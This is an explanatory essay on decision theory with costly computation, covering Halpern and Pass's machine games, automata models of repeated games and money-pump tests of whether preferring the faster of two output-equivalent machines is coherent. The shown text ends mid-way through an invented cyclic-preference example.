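# Preferring a faster machine with the same output: utility that depends on the cost of computing

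## Choosing a procedure instead of an action

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, the agent usually chooses among actions. Its utility, a number it assigns to each possible outcome, depends on its action and the state of the world, but not on how it decided what to do. In a smaller literature, mostly in game theory and computer science, the agent instead chooses a procedure, which is a program that takes in what the agent knows and returns an action. Running a program uses time, memory and electricity, and the agent's utility can also depend on how much of each it uses. Such an agent may prefer the faster of two programs even though both always return the same action.

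*Algorithmic Rationality* (Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, 2014) introduces the idea with a betting problem. A player receives a random odd number n bits long and can say whether it is prime or composite, or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and declining earns $1.

Traditional game theory treats computation as free, so the player should work out the answer and collect the $2, however long the number is. Halpern and Pass find this reasonable for short numbers, but they expect most people to decline once the number is long enough, because the computing will eventually cost more than the extra dollar it earns, for example if it requires buying more powerful computers.

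Guessing is a poor alternative to declining at moderate lengths. A player who is right with probability q gets 2q − 1,000(1 − q) dollars on average, which beats the sure dollar only when q is above 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 percent. But primes become rarer as numbers get longer. A random odd number of n bits is prime with probability of about 2/(n ln 2), so past roughly 2,900 bits fewer than one in 1,002 is prime, and a player who answers "composite" without looking at the number averages more than $1. At 10,000 bits, that answer averages about $1.71. Declining is therefore the wrong response to a very long number. The example still holds, because although computing the correct answer would add only 29 cents to that average, the player should still do it if computing were free.

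### Machines, inputs and steps

Assigning a cost to working out an answer requires a precise definition of computing. The usual one is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. A finite table of rules specifies which symbol to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next, for each combination of current state and symbol under the head. The input is what the tape holds at the start, and the output is what it holds when the machine halts. Applying a rule once is one step, and the step count is the number of steps the machine takes before it halts.

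Halpern and Pass use Turing machines for definiteness, but they do not consider the exact formalism important. Turing machines can calculate anything that ordinary computer programs can, so readers can picture a program in any familiar language without losing much. Game theorists call the input the player's *type*, meaning the private information the player has before acting. In the betting problem, the type is the number itself.

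Two machines can compute the same function in very different amounts of time. Trial division, the schoolroom method for finding primes, shows that 97 is prime in four divisions, by 3, 5, 7 and 9. None of them goes in evenly, and no larger divisor can change the result, because any pair of factors must include one no larger than the square root of 97, which is just under 10. A 64-bit prime needs about two billion divisions, and every two extra bits double the work. For a 200-bit prime, a computer doing a billion divisions a second would need some 20 trillion years.

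In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a primality test that never errs and whose step count grows only as a fixed power of n. Their machine and trial division are *output-equivalent*, meaning they give the same output on every input the agent might face. Trial division is quicker on short numbers, so calling one machine faster is imprecise unless we name the inputs. Halpern and Pass therefore attach a cost to a machine together with its input, not to the machine alone.

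The tests in everyday use are quicker still. They use random numbers, and an ordinary computer can run one on a number a few thousand bits long in seconds. They have a minute chance of error, so strictly they are not output-equivalent to trial division. Anyone with a laptop should therefore take the $2 even for numbers well beyond the size at which a person with pencil and paper would give up. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) acknowledge the fast tests in a footnote to a similar example and ask the reader to suppose that the agent has no computer.

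### Expected utility and equilibrium

The sums above are expected utilities, with dollars standing in for utility. An expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20 comes to €5. The case for choosing the option with the highest expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains. The theorem applies to an agent who can rank any two gambles without going round in circles. It also requires that no gamble is infinitely better than another, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverses their order. If these conditions hold, some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher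 expected utility.

With several players, the best choice for one can depend on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only its own. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would get more if both cooperated. In a game with a single player, an equilibrium is that player's best choice. Halpern and Pass use the term in this sense when they say that computing the answer is the only Nash equilibrium of the prime-number game when computation is free.

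### Limiting computation and charging for it

Before any of these models existed, the British statistician I. J. Good discussed the effort of making decisions in *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper that grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society the previous September. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good observed that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which gives real agents a reason to limit both.

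Three years later the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that economists credited their "economic man" with a skill in computation that nobody has. Simon treated a limit on computing much like a limit on how fast an animal can run. Both constrain what the agent can choose, even though they are part of the agent. He also tried to measure how much computation a selective search could save in chess. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, Simon had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two test positions. He proposed changing the rule of choice so that the agent looks for a good enough option and stops when it finds one.

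Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, described a problem for the theory in a 1967 paper that the encyclopedia quotes. Suppose a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so complying fully with the theory means computing it, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

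In the 1980s two game theorists found ways to account for computation while keeping utility maximisation. Both had players choose a finite automaton, a much simpler device than a Turing machine. An automaton has a fixed number of states, an action for each state, and a rule that determines the next state based on the current state and the other player's last move. An automaton that always cooperates needs only one state, while tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two.

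Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, limited the size of the automata that players may use. Suppose that two players face the dilemma a hundred times. In the last round, neither can be punished later, so both defect. That removes any reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start, which leaves constant defection as the only equilibrium outcome. People in experiments do better than this. To defect against a cooperative opponent only in the last round, a player has to know which round is last, and an automaton needs a hundred states to count a hundred rounds. If the rules exclude automata that large, players can't time a late defection, and cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome. Neyman's theorem is more general and allows limits that may be very high.

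A ceiling also cuts down an enormous set of options. Neyman points out in a later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, that the number of strategies for the hundred-round game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) charged players a fee for the states of their automata instead of capping the number of states. The game repeats endlessly, and in every period players are charged a small amount for each state, including states they never use. The fee is so small that it matters only between automata that earn the same average payoff, in which case the player prefers the one with fewer states. For instance, against an opponent who plays tit for tat, the one-state automaton that always cooperates and the two-state automaton for tit for tat produce the same moves, so the player strictly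 prefers the first. This is already an explicit preference between machines with the same output, though for the smaller machine rather than the faster one. Rubinstein called his measure of complexity "fairly naive" and did not include the effort of finding the best automaton.

Whether a player can prefer the faster of two machines with the same output depends on whether the game sets a limit on steps or a penalty for them. Under a limit of a million steps, a machine that answers after ten steps and one that answers after 999,999 are both allowed, and if their answers agree the player has no reason to favour either. Any penalty per step, however small, makes the faster machine better. A penalty can also act as a limit. In one version of the primality example, Halpern and colleagues subtract nothing for a machine that finishes within 2^20 steps, about a million, and 10 for one that takes longer.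 A right answer is worth 10, so a late right answer is worth nothing.

### Preferences about speed

Halpern and Pass extend Rubinstein's approach. Their players choose Turing machines, and the cost can be running time, memory, program length or some mixture of these. A player's utility depends on all players' inputs, actions and computation costs. They note that an agent may therefore prefer a faster machine to a slower one "even if they give the same output", or to one with a better output. A player may also be happy as long as its machine runs faster than another player's.

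Their brief remark covers three rather different attitudes. The first is a preference for the faster of two error-free primality tests, which gives up nothing. The second is a willingness to accept a worse output for the sake of speed. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that uses a "quick-and-dirty" test, which is usually right, and passes if no answer comes soon. Rubinstein's players would never make that trade, since they consider computing cost only to break ties. The third is a desire to be ahead of a rival, and an agent with this desire may not care about its own step count at all, provided that the rival's is higher. An earlier draft, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008), singles this out as a departure from previous work, in which a player's utility did not depend on the complexity of anyone else's machine. Its example is a player who wants to compute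 an answer before the other does.

Such preferences may not be coherent. Savage suspected that a theory that allows for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, and an agent that gives something up for speed when the output is the same can seem to get nothing in return. If two players each want to have the faster machine, they cannot both succeed, and it is not obvious that there is any pair of machines from which neither would want to switch. Halpern and Pass also assume that players already know the computing cost of each machine and can choose the best one without using any computation. An agent with limited computing power may have to choose a machine without knowing how long it will run, and choosing itself takes computation.

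## How a utility function can include the cost of computing

To judge whether preferences like these are coherent, we need a utility function that expresses them. Halpern and Pass build one by changing the Bayesian game, the standard model of players who hold private information. In a Bayesian game, each player learns its own input and takes an action, and its utility depends on everyone's inputs and actions. In their version, players choose machines instead of actions, and utility also depends on the cost of running those machines.

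### The parts of a machine game

A *Bayesian machine game* has these parts:

- the players, numbered 1 to m
- a set of machines to choose from
- the possible inputs, one for each player and one for "nature" (facts that no player observes), with a probability for every combination
- a complexity function for each player, which assigns a whole number to a machine running on an input
- a utility function for each player

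Each player picks a machine, and then chance draws the inputs. Every machine reads its own input, and also a string of random bits if it randomises. Its output is the player's action. In a two-player game, player 1's utility is

u₁(t, a, c)

where t lists the inputs, a lists the actions and c is the complexity profile, which lists the complexities of both machines. In an important special case, only the player's own complexity matters. Player 1's expected utility from a pair of machines is the average of u₁ over all the inputs and random bits that might come up, weighted by their probabilities.

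The complexity of a run depends only on the parts of the input and random bits that the machine reads. This would make no difference in an ordinary Bayesian game, where a player can ignore information without losing utility. Here reading may add complexity, so a machine that skips half its input can have a lower complexity than one that reads everything and ignores half.

### One agent and four machines

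Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, set out the version for a single agent, which they call a *computational decision problem*. The agent's expected utility from a machine M is

Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

The sum runs over all states of the world s and inputs t. O gives the machine's output and C its complexity. Both can vary with the state because the agent may be unsure what a machine will output or how long it will run. If the agent knows both, and the input determines the right answer, the agent can ignore the state and average over inputs alone.

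Suppose a right answer is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and each step subtracts 0.0001 from utility. Machine A is always right and takes 100 steps, so its utility is 10 − 0.01 = 9.99. Machine B is also always right but takes 10,000 steps, so its utility is 9.00. Machine C takes five steps and is right 95 percent of the time, so its average utility is 9.5 − 0.0005, or about 9.50. The agent prefers A to B although their outputs are identical, and it also prefers C to B, even though C's output is worse.

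A has higher utility than B at any positive charge per step. C has higher utility than B only if the charge exceeds about 0.00005 per step, because C takes 9,995 fewer steps but has an expected payoff half a unit lower. Above about 0.0053 per step, C also has higher utility than A.

Real machines rarely take the same number of steps on every input. Suppose machine D is always right and takes 20 steps on short inputs but 50,000 on long ones. If one input in a hundred is long, D averages about 520 steps, and the agent prefers A. If one in a thousand is long, D averages about 70, and the agent prefers D. The agent's preference between two output-equivalent machines can therefore depend on which inputs it expects.

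### What the complexity can measure

Complexity can be measured by running time, memory, program length, the number of internal states a machine has, or the number of random bits it uses. Halpern and Pass mostly represent complexity as a single number for simplicity, but they note that a list of numbers may sometimes work better.

The complexity can even represent effort made before the machine runs. Some algorithms are harder to think of than others, and a player who already has a working program may have to search for a better one, or may dislike switching. Halpern and Pass describe a recommended program that anyone can download from a web page, while any other program has to be written first. A player could then reasonably keep the recommended program even if an alternative would earn slightly more.

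Halpern and Pass point out a drawback of this freedom. For any strategies that machines can carry out in an ordinary game, a theorist can set the cost of everything else so high that those strategies become an equilibrium. A switching cost can thus "explain" almost any behaviour. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be inferior because changing is a nuisance. That is true, but a particular explanation is informative only if something other than the behaviour itself fixes the size of the cost. In their earlier draft, they suggest measuring the cost of computation in particular games with behavioural experiments.

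### Shapes of cost

The charge of 0.0001 per step is a *linear* cost. Under a linear cost, an agent should stop computing when further work would add less than it costs. Halpern and Pass apply this to an agent that has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and can read a series of noisy signals about it, each at a cost. Suppose each signal is right 70 percent of the time and costs 0.01, and a right guess is worth 1. An agent that goes with the majority is right 92.2 percent of the time after 11 signals and 93.8 percent after 13. The last two signals add about 0.016 to its expected utility before costs, but they cost 0.02. Among machines that read a fixed number of signals, the best one therefore reads 11, however many more are available.

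A *deadline* imposes no penalty up to some number of steps and a large penalty beyond it, as in the primality example, where the limit is 2^20 steps. The expected penalty therefore depends on the chance of being late, not the average running time.

A *coarse* cost is zero for the first steps of a computation and positive for later ones. Halpern and Pass consider it because players who strictly prefer to compute less will settle only for the best possible program for a task, and researchers have proved which program is best for only a few tasks. They also find it natural that a player would not care about small differences in computation.

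A *lexicographic* cost only breaks ties between equal expected payoffs, as in Rubinstein's game. Under such a cost, no saving in steps can make up for even a tiny loss of payoff. This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that no gamble be infinitely better than another, so a single utility number cannot represent the preference in general. But with a finite list of machines, a small enough linear charge produces the same ranking. For the four machines here, any charge below about 0.00005 per step is small enough.

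The table gives the expected utility of each machine under the four kinds of cost, assuming one input in a thousand is long for D.

| Cost | A | B | C | D | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.0001 per step | 9.990 | 9.000 | 9.500 | 9.993 | D, A, C, B |
| Deadline: 10 for taking more than 1,000 steps | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.99 | A, D, C, B |
| Coarse: 10,000 free steps, then 0.0001 each | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.996 | A and B tied, D, C |
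| Lexicographic: average steps break ties | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | D, A, B, C |

All four orders differ. A ranks above B in three of them and ties with B under the coarse cost, because both finish within the free steps.

### Agents who like to compute

Every cost in the table makes extra steps either bad or irrelevant. Halpern and Pass call a utility function *monotone* if it never rises when the agent's own complexity rises and everything else stays the same. For a single agent, this means that

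u(t, a, c) ≥ u(t, a, c′) whenever c ≤ c′

The function is *strictly monotone* if utility always falls as complexity rises. The linear charge is strictly monotone, but the deadline and the coarse cost are only monotone, so they can give the same utility to a fast machine and a slow one.

Suppose one of two output-equivalent machines is never slower than the other and is faster on some input with positive probability. An agent with a strictly monotone utility must prefer the faster machine. Strict monotonicity does not decide between A and D, because each is faster than the other on some inputs.

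Halpern and Pass assume monotonicity only where a theorem needs it. Their definition of a machine game does not require it, so a player may also prefer the slower of two output-equivalent machines. For example, a player who enjoys working through a puzzle might gain 0.0001 from each step, which would make B worth 11 and A only 10.01.

### Three meanings of "same output"

Two machines can give the same output on one particular input and on no others. Given 97, a machine that prints "prime" without reading its input gives the same output as a full primality test, and it is much faster. An agent that chose its machine after seeing the number could in principle always pick a machine that just prints the right answer.

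Halpern and Pass use the payoffs of the betting problem to show why it matters when the agent chooses its machine. The input is a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101. Printing a fixed response is free, but testing whether the number is prime takes longer and costs $2. An agent that must choose its machine before seeing the number should decline the bet, since testing would leave it with nothing and a fixed guess is too risky. Yet for each particular number, either the machine that always prints "prime" or the one that always prints "composite" would earn the full $2.

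This gap does not arise in an ordinary Bayesian game, where the best plan made in advance is still the best after the player sees its input. Such a plan can assign a separate action to every input without lowering the player's utility. A machine that did so here would have to read the number and find the matching answer, which takes time.

The more useful comparison is therefore between output-equivalent machines, which give the same output for every input the agent might face. A fixed guess is not output-equivalent to a primality test, however often the two agree. A and B are output-equivalent, so an agent that picks A over B is not betting on which input it will get.

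Randomised machines need a looser standard of "same output", because even a single machine may give different outputs on the same input. Suppose one machine outputs a single random bit, and another draws 1,000 random bits and outputs 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s. The two will disagree on about half of their runs, but each outputs 1 with probability one half, so their outputs are the same *in distribution*. If random bits are costly, an agent should prefer the first machine. Halpern and Pass use this standard when they replace a trusted go-between with a protocol that the players run themselves. They require the actions to have the same probabilities as before for every combination of inputs.

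### Subtracting the cost

In most of the examples so far, utility is a payoff minus a charge. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality* (2006), build this into their model. They take an ordinary game and give each player a cost for every available strategy. The player's net payoff is

pᵢ(s₁, …, s_N) − cᵢ(sᵢ)

where pᵢ is player i's payoff in the original game, s₁ to s_N are the players' strategies, and cᵢ is the cost of i's own. If two programs make exactly the same moves, the more expensive one is worse by the difference in cost, whatever the opponent does.

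Their main example is a computer chess match for a prize of $100,000. Each side buys either a basic program for $10,000 or an advanced one for $50,000. White wins 55 percent of the games if both use the basic program and 51 percent if both use the advanced one. If only White has the advanced program, White wins 93 percent, and if only Black has it, White wins 13 percent.

Upgrading raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points whichever program Black has. That is worth $38,000, less than the extra $40,000 it costs. Upgrading raises Black's chance by 42 points, which is worth $42,000. So White buys the basic program, Black buys the advanced one, and Black wins 87 percent of the time. White has the advantage when the programs are equal and faces the same prices as Black, but nets an average of $3,000 to Black's $37,000.

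Some of the mathematics of ordinary games still applies when costs are subtracted. In a two-player game with a fixed prize, one player's gain is the other's loss, and such games are comparatively easy to solve. Subtracting costs means the total is no longer fixed, because the money spent on programs goes to neither player. Ben-Sasson and colleagues restore the fixed total by imagining that each player pays its cost to the opponent. This doesn't change either player's incentives, because the money a player receives depends only on the opponent's choice. The imaginary game therefore has the same equilibria as the real one, and simple methods of learning from repeated play converge to them in both.

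The argument works only if a player's cost depends solely on its own strategy. Ben-Sasson and colleagues point out that it would fail if the chess players rented computers and paid for the time they used, since the length of a game also depends on the opponent. In their model, a player who randomises between strategies incurs the average cost of those strategies, with no extra cost for randomising. Halpern and Pass's model can include a cost for the random bits.

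The model can also represent a limit on computing. Neyman's limit on the size of an automaton, for example, becomes a cost that is zero for automata up to that size and infinite for larger ones.

Halpern and Pass allow utility to be a payoff minus a cost, but "do not require this". Their more general form matters when the value of an answer depends on when it arrives. Suppose two randomised machines each give the right answer half the time, and each takes ten steps on half its runs and 10,000 on the other half. The first is right exactly when it takes ten steps, and the second exactly when it takes 10,000. If the agent subtracts any cost that depends only on the number of steps, the two machines are worth the same, because they have the same average payoff and the same average cost. But if a right answer is worth 10 within 1,000 steps and nothing later, the first machine is worth 5 and the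 second is worth 0.

A similar idea appeared earlier in research on medical decision systems. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented at a workshop in 1987, Horvitz (2013) separates the value of what a computation reveals, such as a better diagnosis, from the cost of computing it. That cost includes the delay in treatment and the physician's difficulty in following the program's reasoning. Horvitz combines the value and the cost with a general function, instead of subtracting the cost from the value, because each may depend on the other.

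### What the agent knows before it chooses

All these calculations assume, as Halpern and Pass do, that the agent knows how each machine performs and can choose among them at no computing cost. They consider this appropriate for players who have learned how the machines behave, through either testing or theory. Letting complexity depend on the state of the world allows the agent to be unsure of a machine's running time, but choosing a machine still has no computing cost.

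Ben-Sasson and colleagues keep the choice manageable by considering only a few programs. If the chess players could also write new software, they would have a third option with its own cost and chances of winning. The researchers still assume that both players agree on those chances.

The assumption matters most when machines are close in value. With the linear charge, D is worth only about 0.003 more than A, which equals the charge for 30 steps. An agent that had to work out D's average running time before choosing would lose the whole advantage if the calculation took more than 30 steps.

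## Whether it is coherent to prefer the faster of two equivalent machines

A utility function can represent a preference for machine A, which finds the right answer in 100 steps, over machine B, which finds the same answer in 10,000. That does not make the preference rational, since the same kind of function can represent the preference of someone who enjoys every step and so wants B. A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still hold that an agent should not care which machine it runs.

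### The argument for indifference

The sceptic can argue as follows:

1. What a choice achieves is its output.
2. A rational agent is indifferent between choices that achieve the same thing.
3. A and B have the same output.
4. So a rational agent is indifferent between A and B.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

A and B have the same output by stipulation, but the agent may not know this. In the single-agent model of Halpern and Pass, an agent can give some probability to a state in which a prime number is not prime, because an agent with limited computing power can't rule such states out. An agent who suspects that B is wrong on some inputs has a reason to prefer A that is unrelated to speed. The argument therefore has to be about an agent who knows that the two machines always give the same output.

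Whether a rational agent must be indifferent between choices that achieve the same thing depends on what counts as "the same thing". *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If two choices lead to the same final outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent has no basis for preferring either. Savage similarly wrote that descriptions of the possible states of the world "must leave no relevant aspect undescribed" (quoted in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou 2018). In Mamou's example of a choice between an Italian restaurant and an evening at home, a diner who cares whether the restaurant serves tiramisu has to include that in the description.

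By this standard, a choice achieves more than its output if the agent cares about steps. The final outcome of running A on 97 is then "the answer 'prime', after 100 steps", and that of running B is "the answer 'prime', after 10,000 steps". The sceptic could widen the meaning of "output" to include the step count, but then A and B would have different outputs. Either way, one of the premises is false for this agent.

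The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and those of Savage, allow a rational agent to care about how many steps a computation takes. They restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, not what it may want. Mamou calls the view that rationality requires only this kind of consistency *moderate Humeanism*, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. On this view, an agent can rationally prefer to avoid an extra 9,900 steps.

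Preferring the faster of two equivalent machines is usually quite ordinary. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret worth $1,000,000, locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. A hint gives the first 20 digits. It reveals nothing about the secret, and the agent could open the safe without it by trying every combination. At one try per second, a full search takes almost 35,000 years without the hint and about 12 days with it. Both searches end with the same secret, so if only the output counted, the hint would be worthless. Halpern and Pass expect people to pay for it, just as companies pay to learn about a process that speeds up manufacturing.

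In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) gave a more general reason for including more than the end result. He distinguishes a *culmination outcome*, the end result alone, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how the result came about. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but may refuse to rush over and take it. The guest would end up in the same chair either way, but would mind having grabbed it.

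Sen was mostly interested in who makes a choice and what else was on offer. Running time is a different part of the process, but the distinction still applies because A and B have the same culmination outcome and different comprehensive outcomes. Sen also notes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. People in that position have a reason to care how long judging takes.

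### If anything can be part of the outcome

This defence may justify too much, because an agent that can add anything to the description of an outcome can make any set of preferences look consistent. The philosopher John Broome raised this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). *Can a Humean be moderate?* discusses a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be in the mountains would be cowardly.

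Maurice's preferences are circular, but he can explain them by saying that staying at home is really two outcomes, one in which he has turned down Rome and one in which he has turned down the mountains. His ranking is then not circular, because he puts the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second.

But anyone with circular preferences can use the same defence. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb, who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about holding certain shares when certain others are on offer. He can avoid the circle by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. If that is allowed, no one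 can violate the rule against circular preferences. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean has to accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences".

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar rule, under which two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Both rules require a judgement about which differences matter, and consistency alone doesn't determine which do.

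Filipović doubts that anyone can draw the line in a principled way. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is enough to make two outcomes different, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about Volkswagen are not. Filipović's own suggestion is to stop splitting outcomes and to accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains but not in others. (Preferences are transitive if an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.)

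The defence of Maurice and Herb adds the option they turned down to the description of their outcomes. A preference for speed doesn't need this defence, because A takes 100 steps whatever the agent turned down, if anything. Each machine therefore keeps the same description in every comparison, and transitivity still constrains the agent's preferences. An agent who prefers A to B, and B to giving no answer, has to prefer A to giving no answer. It can't avoid this by claiming that A is a different option when B is not on offer.

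Mamou describes a test by the philosopher James Dreier that is milder than Broome's. The test is whether Maurice would prefer "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice that choice, since Rome is not among the options, and Mamou invents people for whom the test seems to give the wrong result. The corresponding choice between machines is easy to offer, because a user can choose between an answer after 100 steps and the same answer after 10,000.

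Ordinary preferences for speed also pass Broome's stricter test. According to Filipović, Broome justifies a distinction between outcomes by a difference in how good they are. A slow program that delays a patient's treatment or increases an electricity bill makes the outcome worse. The hard case is an agent who would want fewer steps even if they saved no time, energy or money. Broome could consistently say that rationality requires this agent to be indifferent, but that would be a substantive claim about what is worth wanting. The sceptic's argument does not support that claim, because its first premise assumes it.

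### Whether a cost can explain any behaviour

Game theorists face a version of Broome's problem when they use computing costs to explain what people do, as Halpern and Pass concede. High enough switching costs can turn any combination of strategies that machines can carry out into a *dominant-strategy* equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best whatever the others do. Halpern and Pass agree that their framework restricts behaviour only when particular costs are assumed, such as a cost for using memory or random bits.

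Halpern and Pass reply that people really do dislike switching strategies. They also point out that the framework can yield useful advice, for instance for someone designing a cryptographic protocol for users with limited computing power. This second point is a fair defence of the framework as a design tool, since designers can often measure the costs. It is a weaker defence of using the framework to explain behaviour, since theorists usually can't measure them.

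The concession also relies on being free to set a separate cost for each machine. A theorist who says that cost depends on steps, and that more steps are always worse, gives up most of this freedom. With a third machine C, which takes five steps and is right 95 percent of the time, there are six possible rankings without ties. Since A gives the same output as B in fewer steps, every strictly monotone utility ranks A above B, which rules out three of the six. If an agent that knows how both perform chose B over A, that choice would refute every theory of this kind.

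Halpern and Pass's own explanations differ in how much they assume. One of their assumptions, a small cost for reading each signal, explains two findings from psychology because it makes an agent stop early. The first is that people give more weight to early evidence than to late evidence. The second is that two people given the same evidence can end up further apart. Suppose the early evidence points one way and the later, stronger evidence points the other way. Someone who already leaned the first way may become confident enough to stop before reading the rest, while someone who didn't lean that way reads on and changes their mind.

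Halpern and Pass's account of the *status quo bias*, people's tendency to stick with what they have, needs an extra assumption. When Harvard introduced new health plans, older staff who already had a plan were much less likely to choose a new one than newly hired staff were. Halpern and Pass suggest that comparing plans takes effort, and that people with an acceptable plan may reasonably not bother. But William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who reported the Harvard figures, also found that the bias is sometimes stronger when there are more alternatives. To explain this, Halpern and Pass add a cost of getting started, which rises with the number of alternatives even if the person examines only a few.

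That is plausible, but the idea of an extra cost came from the finding, so the finding can't also count as evidence for it. An independent test might measure how long people take to begin comparing plans. If the starting cost is real, someone who faces five plans should take longer to begin than someone who faces three.

Theorists can avoid this objection altogether if they fix the cost function first and then test it on new choices. Suppose an observer assumes that an agent loses a constant but unknown amount of utility per step. A right answer is worth 10, as before. The agent chooses A over C, so it must lose less than about 0.0053 per step. It also chooses C over B, so it must lose more than 0.00005 per step.

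The observer offers the agent a machine that is always right but takes 200,000 steps. The agent can also give no answer, which is worth 0 and takes no steps. If the charge per step is above 0.00005, the total charge for running the machine is more than 10, so the agent should give no answer. If the agent runs the machine anyway, the observer can't explain this by lowering the charge, because a lower charge would contradict the agent's choice of C over B. The observer would have to give up the constant charge or some other assumption about the agent.

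### Paying to swap a slow machine for a fast one

Another way to test whether preferences are coherent is to see whether a trader could exploit them. Gustafsson opens with an academic who, in 1955, is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. But they prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the academic has the original offer back and is $60 poorer. Philosophers call someone in this position a *money pump*.

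Suppose an agent has B and loses 0.0001 of utility per step, so that B is worth 9.00 to it and A is worth 9.99. A trader offers to swap B for A at a price worth 0.50. The agent accepts and ends up with 9.49, up from 9.00. To make money a second time, the trader would have to get the agent to swap A back for B, but the agent would now want at least 0.99 in compensation.

The same holds for any number of machines and trades. An agent that accepts only trades that raise its utility has higher utility after the last trade than before the first, so it can't end up with the machine it started with and less money. A trader who deals only in A and B can take at most 0.99 from this agent and has nothing left to sell it once it has A.

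The agent's first trade is not a money pump, even though the agent pays 0.50 and still gets the same output. In a money pump, as Gustafsson defines it, the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, and this agent never had A to keep. The sceptic might still call the trade a loss, but that requires treating A and B as the same thing, which is the point in dispute. The money-pump test can show that a preference for speed isn't self-defeating, but not whether speed is worth wanting.

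A contributor to the online forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* considers the conclusions of money pump arguments "far less interesting and important" for agents who care about whole histories of the world instead of the states they end up in. An agent who counts steps cares about a small part of the history, which is how the machine reached its answer. But the agent's trades don't change how many steps a machine takes, so the money pump test still applies to it.

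### A rule for speed that goes round in a circle

Some ways of preferring speed fail the test. In this invented example, three machines, X, Y and Z, give the same output as each other on every input, and the agent will face one of three equally likely inputs. The table gives their step counts.

| Machine | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
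| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an agent follows a sensible-looking rule of preferring the machine that is faster on most inputs. With three possible inputs, X is faster than Y on inputs 1 and 2, Y is faster than Z on inputs 1 and 3, and Z is faster than X on inputs 2 and 3. So the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

A trader can exploit this agent without asking for any money. Multiply all the step counts by ten, so that X takes 10, 20 and 30 steps on the three inputs, and suppose that the trader can add idle steps to a machine before handing it over. The agent starts with X and makes three swaps:

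- The trader offers Z with 9 idle steps, which takes 39, 19 and 29 steps. This is faster than X on inputs 2 and 3, so the agent accepts.
- The trader offers Y with 18 idle steps, which takes 38, 48 and 28. This is faster than the agent's current machine on inputs 1 and 3, so the agent accepts.
- The trader offers X with 27 idle steps, which takes 37, 47 and 57. This is faster on inputs 1 and 2, so the agent accepts.

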